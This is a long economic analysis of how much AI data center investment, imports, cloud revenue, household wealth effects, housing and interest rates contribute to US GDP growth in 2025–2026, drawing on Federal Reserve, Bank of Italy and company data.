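Data centers also need imported products other than computers and chips. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a Minneapolis Fed staff report, Waugh (2026) used a large language model to sort US import codes by their relevance to building and running AI infrastructure. He found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Imports of these products grew by 73 percent over the two years, compared with 3 percent for other imports.

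The model classified more than 18,000 products and rated 645 of them as highly relevant. According to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), Waugh got similar results with different prompts and with a coarser method that didn't use a language model. Imports of high- and low-relevance products followed nearly identical trends before 2024. By January 2026, high-relevance imports were 111 percent above their 2023 monthly average, while low-relevance imports were 14 percent below theirs.

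The 23 percent includes imports that didn't go to AI data centers, because the list covers products with other uses, such as refined copper, which also goes into house wiring and car motors. The split in trends after 2023 is better evidence of AI's effect, because ordinary uses of copper or cooling equipment probably didn't take off at the same time. It suggests that most of the growth in these imports came from the AI boom, even if much of their level did not. Their contribution to GDP growth depends on that growth.

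Computer hardware accounts for roughly half of these imports, according to Axios. The rest includes networking gear, cooling systems and electrical equipment, none of which Soto and colleagues subtract. Leaving out networking gear is consistent, since they don't count communication equipment as investment either. Not subtracting the imported cooling and electrical equipment installed in data centers is an omission, but a small one, for the same reason that construction hardly affects their total.

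Waugh also estimated what trade would have looked like if AI-related imports and exports had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023. *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US goods deficit in 2025 would then have been about $194 billion, or nearly 16 percent, smaller. This is the difference between the $265 billion of imports and the $71 billion of exports that Waugh attributes to AI. It doesn't mean the boom reduced GDP by $194 billion.

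Tariff policy has helped keep the import share high. The average tariff on AI-related goods was 4.5 percent at the end of 2025, compared with 12.1 percent on other goods, and exemptions covered about 69 percent of AI-related imports. The administration largely kept the exemptions when it rebuilt its tariffs in 2026, after the Supreme Court struck many of them down.

A 25 percent tariff on advanced semiconductors, imposed in January 2026, also exempts products bound for US data centers. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* describes the exemption as provisional and dependent on a Commerce Department report that was due on July 1 but had not appeared. The American Action Forum calculated that a 25 percent tariff without exemptions would cost US businesses and consumers nearly $31 billion a year.

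If the tariff exemptions ended, companies wouldn't necessarily switch to American equipment. Tariffs might instead make data centers more expensive or delay them. Chinn thinks there are few domestic substitutes for these imports. That makes it unlikely that imported servers have displaced much US production so far. Uncertainty about the exemptions also gives companies a reason to import early, which is one of the main problems for import-adjusted estimates.

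### Which way the errors run

An import-adjusted estimate is only as good as the match between the imports it subtracts and the investment it counts. The match is poor in several ways:

| Problem | Effect on AI's estimated contribution |
|---|---|
| Companies import equipment in one quarter and install it later | Too low at first, too high later |
| Subtracted imports include household laptops, or chips for cars | Too low |
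| The estimate ignores foreign chips in servers assembled in the US | Too high |
| The trade weight is too small for servers | Too high |
| Exports of computers unrelated to AI offset imports | Too high |
| US chip designers earn money on equipment made abroad | Too low |
| Statisticians record servers as intermediate inputs, not investment | Too low |
| All software counts as AI | Too high |

Stockpiling is probably the biggest problem with estimates for single quarters. These estimates leave out inventories, which GDP includes, so they subtract stockpiled equipment when it is imported but don't add it as investment until later.

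This seems to have happened in early 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues report that imports of computers grew by 236 percent in the first quarter, while investment in computers grew by 104 percent. If both rates are annualized, as the investment figure is, imports rose by about 35 percent in the quarter and investment by about 20 percent. Imports may have started from a different level, so the rates don't show exactly how much equipment went into storage, but they suggest that 0.3 and 0.50 are both too low for that quarter.

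The staff note's estimates for the next two quarters look too high for the same reason. Computer investment added 0.38 and 0.34 points, with almost nothing subtracted for trade. US factories almost certainly didn't supply all the extra machines. Some probably came out of storage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Carpinelli and colleagues show that computer imports kept rising, by 47 and 24 percent in the two quarters. Higher exports or later revisions may account for the rest.

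The third quarter of 2026 also shows signs of stockpiling. Analysts quoted by Kommersant link the import surge to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products, such as ingots and wafers, that was due to take effect on December 4. James Hamilton noted on Econbrowser that, in BEA's first estimate for the quarter, rising inventories made the biggest difference from the previous quarter. He didn't say what was in them, so the link to AI equipment is only a guess. If it is right, Chinn's zero is partly due to timing.

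Averaging over a year or more removes most of this error, because companies eventually install what they import. It doesn't help with imports that never become US investment, which matter most when an estimate subtracts all semiconductors. These imports may distort growth less than their size suggests. They would distort it substantially only if demand for chips in cars and household electronics were growing quickly, and the flat trend in Waugh's non-AI imports gives little reason to think that imports for ordinary uses were.

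Income from chip design causes an error that is harder to correct, and averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose a US company imports a server for $100, and $40 of that is an American designer's margin on chips made in Taiwan, so only $60 is foreign output. If statisticians record the $40 as an export of services, GDP is correct, but AI's import-adjusted contribution is still too low, because none of these estimates adds that export back. If statisticians don't record it, GDP is too low as well.

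Nobody has a good figure for how much this changes the estimates. The effect could be large because AI chips are the most expensive item in a data center, and Carpinelli and colleagues describe the hardware industry as a set of oligopolies with high profit margins. Their separate output-side estimates for the first half of 2025 are slightly higher than their import-adjusted ones, which fits the idea that subtracting imports takes out too much.

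Goldman Sachs also concluded that official GDP was missing AI output. Its analysts started with company revenue and subtracted price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad and imported inputs. Fortune (2025) reports that this left about $160 billion of US output since 2022, of which official GDP had included $45 billion. The larger figure amounts to 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, and the official one to 0.1. Both mostly cover the period before investment rose sharply, so they can't replace the estimates for 2025 and 2026. The Overshoot also argued in August 2025 that official methods were probably missing some of the investment by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

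Errors that make the estimate too high matter just as much. Software is the clearest example, since it provides most of the staff note's import-adjusted contribution. If half of the software contribution had nothing to do with AI, the five-quarter average would fall from 0.56 to about 0.38 percentage points. Counting the missing design income would have to add nearly 0.2 points to annual growth to offset that.

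Trade data suggest another large subtraction for imports in the fourth quarter of 2026. The goods deficit rose from $135.1 billion in September to $149.5 billion in October as imports of capital goods and industrial supplies increased, according to Econbrowser. If many of those imports are servers that companies won't install until 2027, AI's import-adjusted contribution to growth will look small in the fourth quarter and then recover, even if companies keep building data centers at the same pace.

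## What company accounts, building data and cloud sales show

Company accounts show more directly than trade data how fast data centers are being built. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of that money went abroad or into things other than AI, so the total doesn't measure US investment in AI. It also excludes sales from finished data centers, which could keep adding to growth after investment levels off.

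### What the largest companies are spending

These are Fitzgerald's figures for capital expenditure worldwide, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Q3 2026 | Change from Q3 2025 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | about +30% | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | +84% | 720–740 |

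Microsoft's quarterly figures are approximate, because they are what remains of the totals after subtracting the other three companies.

The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Amazon alone spent $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Melissa Otto of S&P Global puts technology companies' total capital expenditure at $404 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

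The companies have been vaguer about 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta declined to give a figure but plans to keep investing heavily, according to Yicai's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars.

Otto's totals rise by $386 billion in 2026 and $410 billion in 2027. The growth rate falls from 96 to 52 percent, but the dollar increase hardly changes. If the US share of the spending stayed the same, the gross contribution to US growth would be about as large in 2027 as in 2026.

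Spending by the four companies looks set to level off in the fourth quarter. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves roughly $205 to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about what they spent in the third. Spending at that level would add little to growth in the quarter. The guidance may be too low, since it has already risen from about $640 billion at the start of the year. Amazon's guidance also covers only cash spending, while its quarterly figure in the table includes some leases.

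### Why this isn't US investment

Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. US companies probably have a larger share of their own capacity there, because much of the capacity elsewhere is in China and belongs to Chinese firms. But US companies still spend a lot abroad. Companies also count land in their spending, which BEA leaves out.

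Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, D'Innocenzio notes, and Amazon also builds warehouses for its shops. Its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, so about 35 percent went to the rest of the company.

By contrast, Soto and colleagues warn that company figures could increasingly understate AI investment as hyperscalers lease more data centers from others. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. BEA counts the construction as it happens, but most of the cost isn't part of Meta's capital expenditure.

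Alphabet is also renting computing capacity from other cloud companies because it doesn't have enough of its own, according to S&P Global (2026). Alphabet records the rent as an operating cost, while the servers appear in another company's accounts.

These differences make comparisons with official data difficult. US companies of all kinds spent about $271 billion on computers in 2025, including office laptops. Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* that data center construction ran at about $40 billion a year in the first half. The two add up to about $310 billion, well below Otto's $404 billion. But if the companies spent a third of that $404 billion abroad or on things like warehouses, the remaining $270 billion would fit within the official total.

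### Klein's case that GDP is too low

Matthew Klein, who writes The Overshoot, thinks some of the spending is probably missing from official data. In August 2025 he estimated that US GDP would be about 0.4 percent higher than reported if the data fully captured capital expenditure by Oracle and the four companies above. That is around $120 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. On the official figures, spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment above its earlier trend had made GDP only 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger. With the missing spending included, he put the effect at about 0.6 percent.

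The 0.4 percent is a gap in the level of GDP. If it built up over the two years from mid-2023, official data understated annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

Failing to count some investment doesn't always make GDP too low. If BEA misses an imported server in both imports and investment, the errors cancel out in GDP. If it counts the server as an import but not as investment, GDP is too low. That mistake is more plausible, because imports go through customs whether or not anyone later identifies them as investment. Missing US-made equipment would also make GDP too low.

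But a comparison with company accounts can exaggerate the gap if it counts land or foreign data centers. BEA has also reopened its investment figures for revision since August 2025, so some of the missing spending may now be in GDP.

### Data center construction

The Census Bureau measures construction by the value of work done each month. Data center construction rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Brandsaas and colleagues. Industrial Info Resources reports a BEA figure of $44.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up 28 percent from a year earlier. The company describes this as spending in that quarter alone, but the figure is almost certainly an annual rate, because otherwise construction would have roughly quadrupled, not grown 28 percent.

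These figures are small compared with the companies' spending because they leave out the servers. Klein found that by mid-2025 the increase in data center construction had only offset a slowdown in warehouse building. Spending on new chip factories was far larger than either.

Data on construction starts suggest a stronger 2026. *September 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) puts starts through July at $84.1 billion, nearly three times the amount a year earlier. Starts usually run ahead of Census spending because they record a project's whole value when work begins, while Census spreads it over the construction period. They also vary widely from month to month, and July's total was only $2.7 billion, compared with an average of $12 billion a month for the year to date. Part of the increase from a year earlier comes from a sharp rise in the cost per square foot.

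Counts of planned projects are less reliable. Construction Dive cites a database compiled from permits, company websites and news stories, in which the number of planned US data centers rose 203 percent between March and August 2026 and the number of operating ones rose 124 percent. The number of operating data centers is very unlikely to have more than doubled in five months, so better tracking probably explains much of both increases.

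### Adding up individual projects

Brandsaas and colleagues estimate data center investment from the plans for each project, including its equipment. Their data come from Dodge Construction Network and run from 2003 to September 2025. Dodge also supplies the list of projects that the Census Bureau surveys. New plans averaged about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, then totaled almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

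Most of those projects hadn't broken ground, so the economists used 1,711 earlier ones to estimate what usually happens to a plan. A third never started construction. The others took an average of 11 months to start. Construction time depends on a project's value, V, in billions of dollars:

months to build = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(V)

By this formula, a $1 billion data center takes about 19 months to build. The model spreads the cost evenly, so the project adds about $53 million of investment a month, or $630 million at an annual rate. Total investment in a given month is the sum for all projects under construction.

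The economists then ran 1,000 simulations in which each plan had a one-in-three chance of failing. On average, investment rose from an annual rate of $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion at the end of 2025 and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the middle 90 percent of simulations, that last figure ranged from $240 billion to $450 billion. The range is wide mainly because a few projects are so large that the total depends on whether they go ahead.

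The 2027 result depends on how many new plans companies make. The investment figures here are annual rates in the fourth quarter, and the contributions are percentage points of GDP growth before adjusting for inflation.

| New plans compared with 2024–2025 | Investment, 2026 | Investment, 2027 | Contribution, 2026 | Contribution, 2027 | Import-adjusted, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | $413 billion | $357 billion | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
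| The same | $464 billion | $612 billion | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Twice as many | $526 billion | $921 billion | 1.11 | 1.21 | 0.53 |

In the middle case, investment rises by almost a third in 2027 but contributes half as much to growth as in 2026. Companies have to keep adding to their investment plans to keep the contribution steady.

The simulated totals closely match the economists' own measure from the national accounts, which adds data center construction to computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend. But that comparison stops in 2025, before most of the projected increase. The construction formula is also uncertain for the largest projects, which matter most. Under the formula, a $10 billion campus takes only 24 months to build, and the sample had construction times for just 48 projects worth more than $250 million. If giant campuses take longer, the model places their spending too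 early.

Official data for early 2026 roughly support the projected total. US companies spent about $370 billion on computers, at an annual rate, in the first quarter. If two-thirds of that went to data centers, total data center spending, including construction, was about $290 billion a year, which is close to the projected rise from $180 billion to $370 billion.

However, the mix of spending differs from the one Brandsaas and colleagues assume, which is 30 percent US structures and 70 percent equipment. They also assume that 80 percent of the equipment is imported, which leaves 44 percent of the spending as domestic. On the rough figures for early 2026, structures were only about 15 percent of spending, which would lower the domestic share to about 32 percent. The middle case's import-adjusted contribution for 2026 would then be about 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.4.

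### What the computing industries produce

Statisticians can also calculate GDP by adding up each industry's value added, which is its sales minus the cost of the goods and services it used up in production. This avoids having to match imports to investment, because a server made in Taiwan isn't part of any US industry's output.

Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that three computing-related industries together contributed 0.48 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.69 in the second, about 40 percent of growth over the half-year on the data available then. Their import-adjusted estimates based on investment were 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points for the same quarters.

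More than half of the 0.69 points came from computer systems design, which includes a lot of ordinary programming and IT consulting. Makers of computers and electronics contributed 0.17 points. Data processing and internet services, the group closest to running AI data centers, contributed 0.14. The computing industries were growing fast, but these figures aren't good evidence that AI services were already a major source of growth.

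### How quickly a server rack pays for itself

Carpinelli and colleagues expect that within a few quarters, services from new data centers will add about as much to GDP as the investment that built them. They base this partly on the economics of one Nvidia server rack with 72 AI chips.

| Per rack | $ million |
|---|---|
| Nvidia server rack | 3.0 |
| Land, building, power, cooling and other costs | 1.5 |
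| Total to deploy | 4.5 |
| Yearly rent, lowest quote | 6.6 |
| Yearly rent, highest quote | 10.1 |
| Yearly operating cost | 0.2 |

The time needed to recover the cost is

payback in years = cost to deploy ÷ (yearly rent × share of time rented × share of list price paid − yearly operating cost)

If customers rent the rack all year at list price, this gives five to eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate about a year, with a large margin of error because they lack figures for idle time, breakdowns, overheads and discounts. The next table uses the lowest rent to show how much idle time and discounts could change the result.

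| Share of time rented | Share of list price paid | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.7 years |
| 80% | 70% | 1.3 years |
| 60% | 50% | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 40% | 4.0 years |

The assumption that computing capacity is fully used has held up well in 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales rose 39 percent in the year to the third quarter, to $46.0 billion, their fastest growth in nearly five years. Google Cloud's revenue rose 63 percent to $20 billion in the first quarter, according to Capital Brief. Alphabet also rents expensive capacity from competitors, which it would have little reason to do if its own servers were idle.

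Rental prices are harder to judge because the quotes date from October 2025 and large customers negotiate private discounts. AWS's operating profit rose from about 35 to 39 percent of sales over the past year, which would be surprising if rents had collapsed, although AWS also sells many services unrelated to AI. Efficiency gains could push rents down later. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI assistant, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If other companies did the same, they would need far fewer chips unless people used AI much more. Even if rents fell by 30 percent a year, payback in the second row of the table would still take only about 1.4 years.

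Amazon's results suggest that the actual payback is slower than the rack calculation implies. AWS's annualized sales rose by about $52 billion over the past year. A year ago it was investing at an annual rate of about $100 billion, so each dollar of investment seems to have brought in roughly 50 cents of extra yearly sales, compared with $1.50 to $2.20 in the rack calculation. Amazon's operating cash flow also suggests a slow payback, of about three years. It rose by $38 billion in the year to September 2026, after the company had spent $116 billion on property and equipment in the previous 12 months.

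This comparison is crude because Amazon's cash flow includes its shops, some investment replaces old equipment, and many new data centers aren't bringing in revenue yet. Still, two or three years looks more realistic than one year for a whole company.

A three-year payback is fine if servers last six years, the useful life Alphabet generally assumes for servers and networking equipment. It leaves little profit if they last three or four. Heat can wear AI chips out, and better chips make them obsolete, but Carpinelli and colleagues note that owners can move old chips to less demanding work. The assumed life also affects reported profits. About 65 percent of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter, or up to $33 billion, went to servers and networking equipment. Spreading $33 billion over six years gives an annual expense of $5.5 billion, compared with $11 billion over three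 years.

GDP doesn't subtract depreciation. A server rack that earns $6 million a year from final users adds about that much to GDP each year it runs, even if it is worthless after three years.

### Whether AI services could replace investment

The weakest assumption in the Bank of Italy argument is that data centers sell mostly to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on this. They argue that most businesses outside the AI industry are still at an early stage of using AI, so a large share of sales probably goes to final users.

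AI services sold to other businesses are intermediate inputs. If an accounting firm spends $1 million on AI and earns the same revenue as before, the cloud company's value added rises by $1 million and the accounting firm's falls by $1 million. GDP rises only if the accounting firm produces more or frees up workers who produce something elsewhere.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that cloud customers are mostly businesses. Nearly all the new AWS agreements that Amazon lists are with companies, and Amazon says Fortune 500 companies are spending almost seven times as much as a year ago on its service for running AI models. Foreign customers count as final users, but US exports of computer services were growing by only about $8 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.03 percent of GDP. AI companies that rent servers to train new models also count as final users, but sales to them depend on the same boom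 and would probably fall with it.

The three largest cloud companies had revenue of about $350 billion in the four quarters to late 2025. If that revenue grew 40 percent, about as fast as AWS is growing now, it would rise by roughly $140 billion in a year.

| Share produced in the US | Share sold to final users | Addition to GDP | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $140 billion | 0.5 points |
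| 75% | 50% | $53 billion | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 25% | $18 billion | 0.1 points |

These figures count conventional cloud services as AI and ignore price changes. They also leave out smaller cloud providers and whatever AI companies earn above their computing costs. Federal Reserve staff estimate that AI investment contributed an average of 0.56 points after subtracting imports, so only the most generous row comes close to replacing that contribution.

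Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If sales at all three companies grew at that pace, the yearly increase in revenue would nearly double within two years, and the contribution in the middle row would rise from 0.2 to about 0.35 points. But Amazon also plans to spend much more to make that growth possible.

AI services are therefore more likely to replace rising investment as a source of GDP growth than to make up for a fall in investment. If companies kept spending the same amount each year, investment would stop adding to growth, but they would still be installing new servers and could sell more services. Alphabet estimates that servers last six years, so this could continue for about that long, until most new servers were replacing old ones. If companies cut spending sharply, they would add less capacity to sell, and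 GDP would lose the US-made part of the lost investment long before services could replace it.

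## Effects on household spending, housing, prices and interest rates

AI affects growth in ways that don't show up as AI investment. Rising share prices have added to growth by leading richer households to spend more, while higher interest rates and competition for workers and equipment have probably reduced it by holding back home building and other investment. Economists haven't measured any of these effects well. By a rough estimate, the indirect effects nearly cancel out and AI adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to US growth, but anything from zero to a little over one point is plausible.

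### Why the accounts can't show growth without AI

Suppose a data center project pays $40 million to American builders, electricians and programmers. If they would otherwise have been out of work, then without AI the economy would lose the $40 million, plus whatever they would have spent from their wages. If they would otherwise have been working on other projects, such as apartment buildings, it would lose very little. The national accounts look the same in both cases, so they can't show how much the economy would lose without AI.

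Economists describe the first case with a multiplier, the total change in output for each extra dollar of spending. Menzie Chinn argues on Econbrowser that AI's short-run effect depends on the multipliers for investment and imports, and that both may be small because the US makes few substitutes for the imported equipment. He makes an exception for data centers and power stations, which local workers have to build. But construction added an average of 0.05 points to growth in the Federal Reserve staff estimates, so even a multiplier of two would raise its contribution to only 0.1 points.

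How much AI investment displaces other economic activity also depends on how many people are looking for work. US unemployment averaged about 4.4 percent in the second half of 2025 and was 4.1 percent in August 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026). When fewer people are unemployed, new AI projects are more likely to take workers from other jobs, so AI investment probably displaced more activity in 2026 than in 2025.

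### Share prices and household spending

The wealth effect is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) estimates that households spend an extra four cents for each dollar of share gains and two cents for each dollar of housing wealth. Other estimates for shares range from two cents to five. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses two cents, while Ma (2025) reports five, up from less than two in 2010. On these estimates, a $10 trillion rise in the value of shares would eventually raise spending by $200 billion to $500 billion a year, or 0.7 to 1.7 percent of a $30 trillion economy.

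The newsletter econjared assumes 3.5 cents of extra spending for each dollar of a more than $15 trillion gain in the value of S&P 500 companies over a year. This gives over $500 billion, about 1.5 percent of GDP, spread over a number of years. Foreign investors own some of those shares, and their gains add little to consumer spending in the US.

Shares made up nearly 40 percent of US household wealth in 2025, compared with 15 percent in France, according to *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, written by Bigot and Espic (2026) for the Banque de France. Richer households own most of the shares and tend to spend less of each extra dollar than poorer ones do, so Bigot and Espic treat the wealth of the richest 20 percent of households by income separately from everyone else's.

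Bigot and Espic's model relates quarterly growth in consumption to income, government transfers, credit, share prices and unemployment. In the model, spending also tends to return to the long-run level that income and wealth can support. They estimated these relationships on data from 1990 to 2019 and applied them to later years. Rising wealth explained about half of the 2.1 percent growth in consumption in 2025.

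In August 2026, Chinn used this result on Econbrowser to work out what would happen if household wealth stopped growing. Real household net worth rose 5 percent in 2025 and, on the French estimate, added about one percentage point to consumption growth. If real wealth stayed flat in 2026, that contribution would disappear. Consumption is a little over two-thirds of GDP, so GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a point lower. Shares had already risen by the summer, and Chinn estimated that a fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 between June and December would leave real wealth flat for the year.

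The calculation assumes that:

- the French model is right about 2025, and its relationships still hold in 2026
- households react within the year, although some of the spending from 2025's gains was probably still to come
- all the lost consumption would have been American-made, when some of it would have been imported
- the Federal Reserve doesn't cut interest rates in response

The last three assumptions make the estimated loss too large. The model's link between share prices and spending may also be correlation rather than causation, since share prices tend to rise when investors expect a strong economy, and households may spend more for the same reason.

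The French estimate for 2025 is several times as large as Goldman Sachs's. InvestingLive (2025) reports that Goldman's analysts estimated that changes in wealth took 0.2 percentage points off annualized consumption growth in the second quarter of 2025 and added 0.3 points in the third, largely through higher-income households. They expected wealth to add about 0.2 points over the following year if share and house prices rose in line with the economy.

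Economist Dean Baker makes a simpler case for a large wealth effect in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). Total wages rose only 0.6 percent after inflation over the past year, while consumption grew at an annualized 3.8 percent in the third quarter, on BEA's first estimate. He concludes that people are running down savings and, more importantly, that richer households are spending more because their shares have risen in value. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. According to *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman's analysts also credit a fiscal stimulus earlier in the year and expect consumer spending to slow as it fades.

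AI also caused only part of the rise in wealth, since some of the S&P 500's gain of about 80 percent between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025 would have happened without it. If AI accounted for half of the increase in household wealth in 2025, the French estimate implies that AI-driven share gains added about a third of a percentage point to GDP growth. Nobody knows the right fraction, and the result depends on it as much as on how many cents households spend from each extra dollar of wealth.

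### Housing and other investment

Housing investment fell at an annualized rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's first estimate, after rising 2.8 percent in the second. It has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Lichtenberg reports that a homebuilders' index of buyer traffic dropped to 18 in early October, its lowest in almost 15 years, and that Goldman expects housing investment to fall at a 5 percent rate in the fourth quarter.

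Some news reports blame AI directly for the housing slump. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) states that data centers "squeezed out home building" but gives no evidence. The slump also started before most of the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2025, housing investment was already 15.3 percent below its 2021 peak, according to Angry Bear's *Strong Q3 GDP, but long leading components are mixed* (2025).

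Mortgage rates are the most obvious cause. The rate on a 30-year mortgage rose from about 6 percent in late February 2026, just before the Iran war, to almost 7.3 percent by early October. Krugman (2026), in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*, calculates that this adds $431 to the monthly payment on a $500,000 loan. But Baker notes that most of the past year's increase came in the two months before his article of October 30. Builders take time to react, so a jump that recent can't explain much of the fall between July and September. It should have more effect on the fourth quarter.

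ING (2026) attributes weak home building to mortgage rates and to poor affordability after the post-pandemic surge in house prices. Housing would probably have had a mediocre 2026 even without the AI boom.

Other kinds of construction are also weak. In August, ING found that data centers and power generation were the only sectors where construction spending was growing. Baker dates the decline in structures other than data centers to the start of 2025. In September, the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book* (2026), a regular survey of local business conditions, reported that residential construction was falling and nonresidential construction was rising, in some places mostly because of data centers.

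Business investment outside computers and software has also declined as a share of GDP, according to Econbrowser's *The Marginal Efficiency of Investment Equation Interpreted in 2024-26* (2026). Its level is below its recent peak even excluding AI-related structures, as Chinn shows in Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026).

This pattern is consistent with crowding out, but it has other causes as well. ING attributes the drop in technology industry construction, excluding data centers, to the end of a boom that followed the 2022 CHIPS Act, which provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductors. Those factories would have been finished with or without AI. Spending on industrial equipment grew at an annualized 24.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with AI depriving other businesses of capital, though a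 single quarter can be a fluke.

Baker thinks competition for workers and materials now matters more than interest rates. He cites widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and adds that deportations have made the shortage worse. His view is plausible, especially near large projects, because data centers need electricians and other tradespeople who also build homes and offices. The economist Neil Dutta had already suggested in Fortune (2025) that the concentration of data centers could tighten some local housing markets.

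National data give this argument less support. Average hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent in the year to August 2026, more slowly than a year earlier. That doesn't rule out shortages in particular trades, because construction workers are a small part of the average. In housing, however, the collapse in buyer traffic suggests weak demand rather than a shortage of workers. If builders had plenty of customers and too few workers, buyers would be waiting for homes.

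*The Investment Channel of Monetary Policy* (Drechsel, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how individual firms' investment reacts to Federal Reserve policy, supports Baker's ranking for business investment. Most firms responded little in most periods, and only about 5 percent of observations showed a strong response. Higher rates may therefore have reduced other companies' investment only slightly. They affect home buyers more, because most home buyers borrow for decades and a higher rate raises the monthly payment immediately.

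Even a large percentage fall in housing investment has a modest effect on GDP. Housing investment is about 4 percent of the economy, so a 3.3 percent decline takes about 0.13 points off annualized growth. The loss from crowding out could be bigger, because it should be measured against what housing investment would have done without AI. If it would have grown at 5 percent, AI's effect on housing would have lowered GDP growth by about 0.3 points.

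### Why long-term interest rates have risen

The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, which strongly influences mortgage rates, has risen about one percentage point over the past year. Baker says the generally accepted view is that AI spending accounts for most of the increase, but he isn't sure he agrees. His alternative explanation is that investors now expect the Federal Reserve to keep its policy rate higher in the near future. Krugman's best guess, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026), is that the AI investment boom is the main cause, reinforced by inflation from the Iran war.

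AI could raise Treasury yields because the companies building data centers borrow from many of the same investors as the government. In Econbrowser's *Portfolio Balance vs. Loanable Funds* (2026), Chinn discusses the finance economist Hanno Lustig's argument that Treasuries have become riskier, making high-quality corporate bonds a closer substitute for them. If so, large bond sales to fund AI compete more directly with government debt. Chinn finds some support for this argument in the small gap between corporate and Treasury yields.

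The September minutes contain more direct evidence. Yields on two- to ten-year Treasuries had risen about 0.35 percentage points since the July meeting, partly because of strong economic data and higher expectations for the policy rate. Market commentators also cited geopolitics, uncertainty over the Treasury's debt buyback program, and competition for capital from AI companies' heavy borrowing. According to the minutes, hyperscalers were paying unusually wide spreads over other borrowers because they were issuing so much debt. Investors therefore wanted extra compensation to hold AI debt, but the spreads don't measure how much AI raised the government's own borrowing costs.

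Other explanations have evidence behind them too:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it as the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI borrowing and investment | Heavy debt issuance, and wide spreads on hyperscaler bonds | Yields have been rising since 2022, before the AI boom |
| War and energy prices | Oil and yields rose together in March 2026 and again from July | By September yields were well above their spring level, but oil was cheaper |
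| Tariffs | They raised consumer prices | Expected inflation over 5 to 30 years has hardly moved |
| Government borrowing | Long-term yields rose more than short-term ones, and some low-debt countries escaped | Debt builds up slowly, so it doesn't easily explain a sudden jump |
| Higher expected policy rates | Markets raised their forecasts for the policy rate in August and September | US one-year yields are lower than in early 2023, while 30-year yields are higher |

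In *Why are yields rising?*, Rangvid (2026) compares ten-year government bond yields in the US, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, which rose by an average of one percentage point between late February and September. He finds that oil prices explain part of that rise, but they can't explain why yields also rose in earlier years, when oil was getting cheaper. In early 2023, a 30-year Treasury paid about one percentage point less than a one-year Treasury, and now it pays about one point more. Long-run inflation expectations have stayed flat, so Rangvid thinks investors want more compensation for risk, most likely because of government deficits and debt.

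In *Anatomy of the Global Bond Market Sell-Off*, Brooks (2026) also dates the rise in yields to 2022 and notes that it has affected almost every advanced economy except low-debt safe havens such as Switzerland and Sweden. An AI boom in the US could push up yields abroad, since investors can move money between countries, so a global rise doesn't rule out AI as a cause. But it would be odd for AI borrowing to raise yields in France and not in Switzerland. Government debt explains that difference better, although investors also buy Swiss bonds for safety when they are worried.

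The European Central Bank's chief economist, Philip Lane, attributes the rise in long-term euro yields since 2024 largely to higher compensation for risk, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Lane links rise in long-term euro yields to global forces* (2026).

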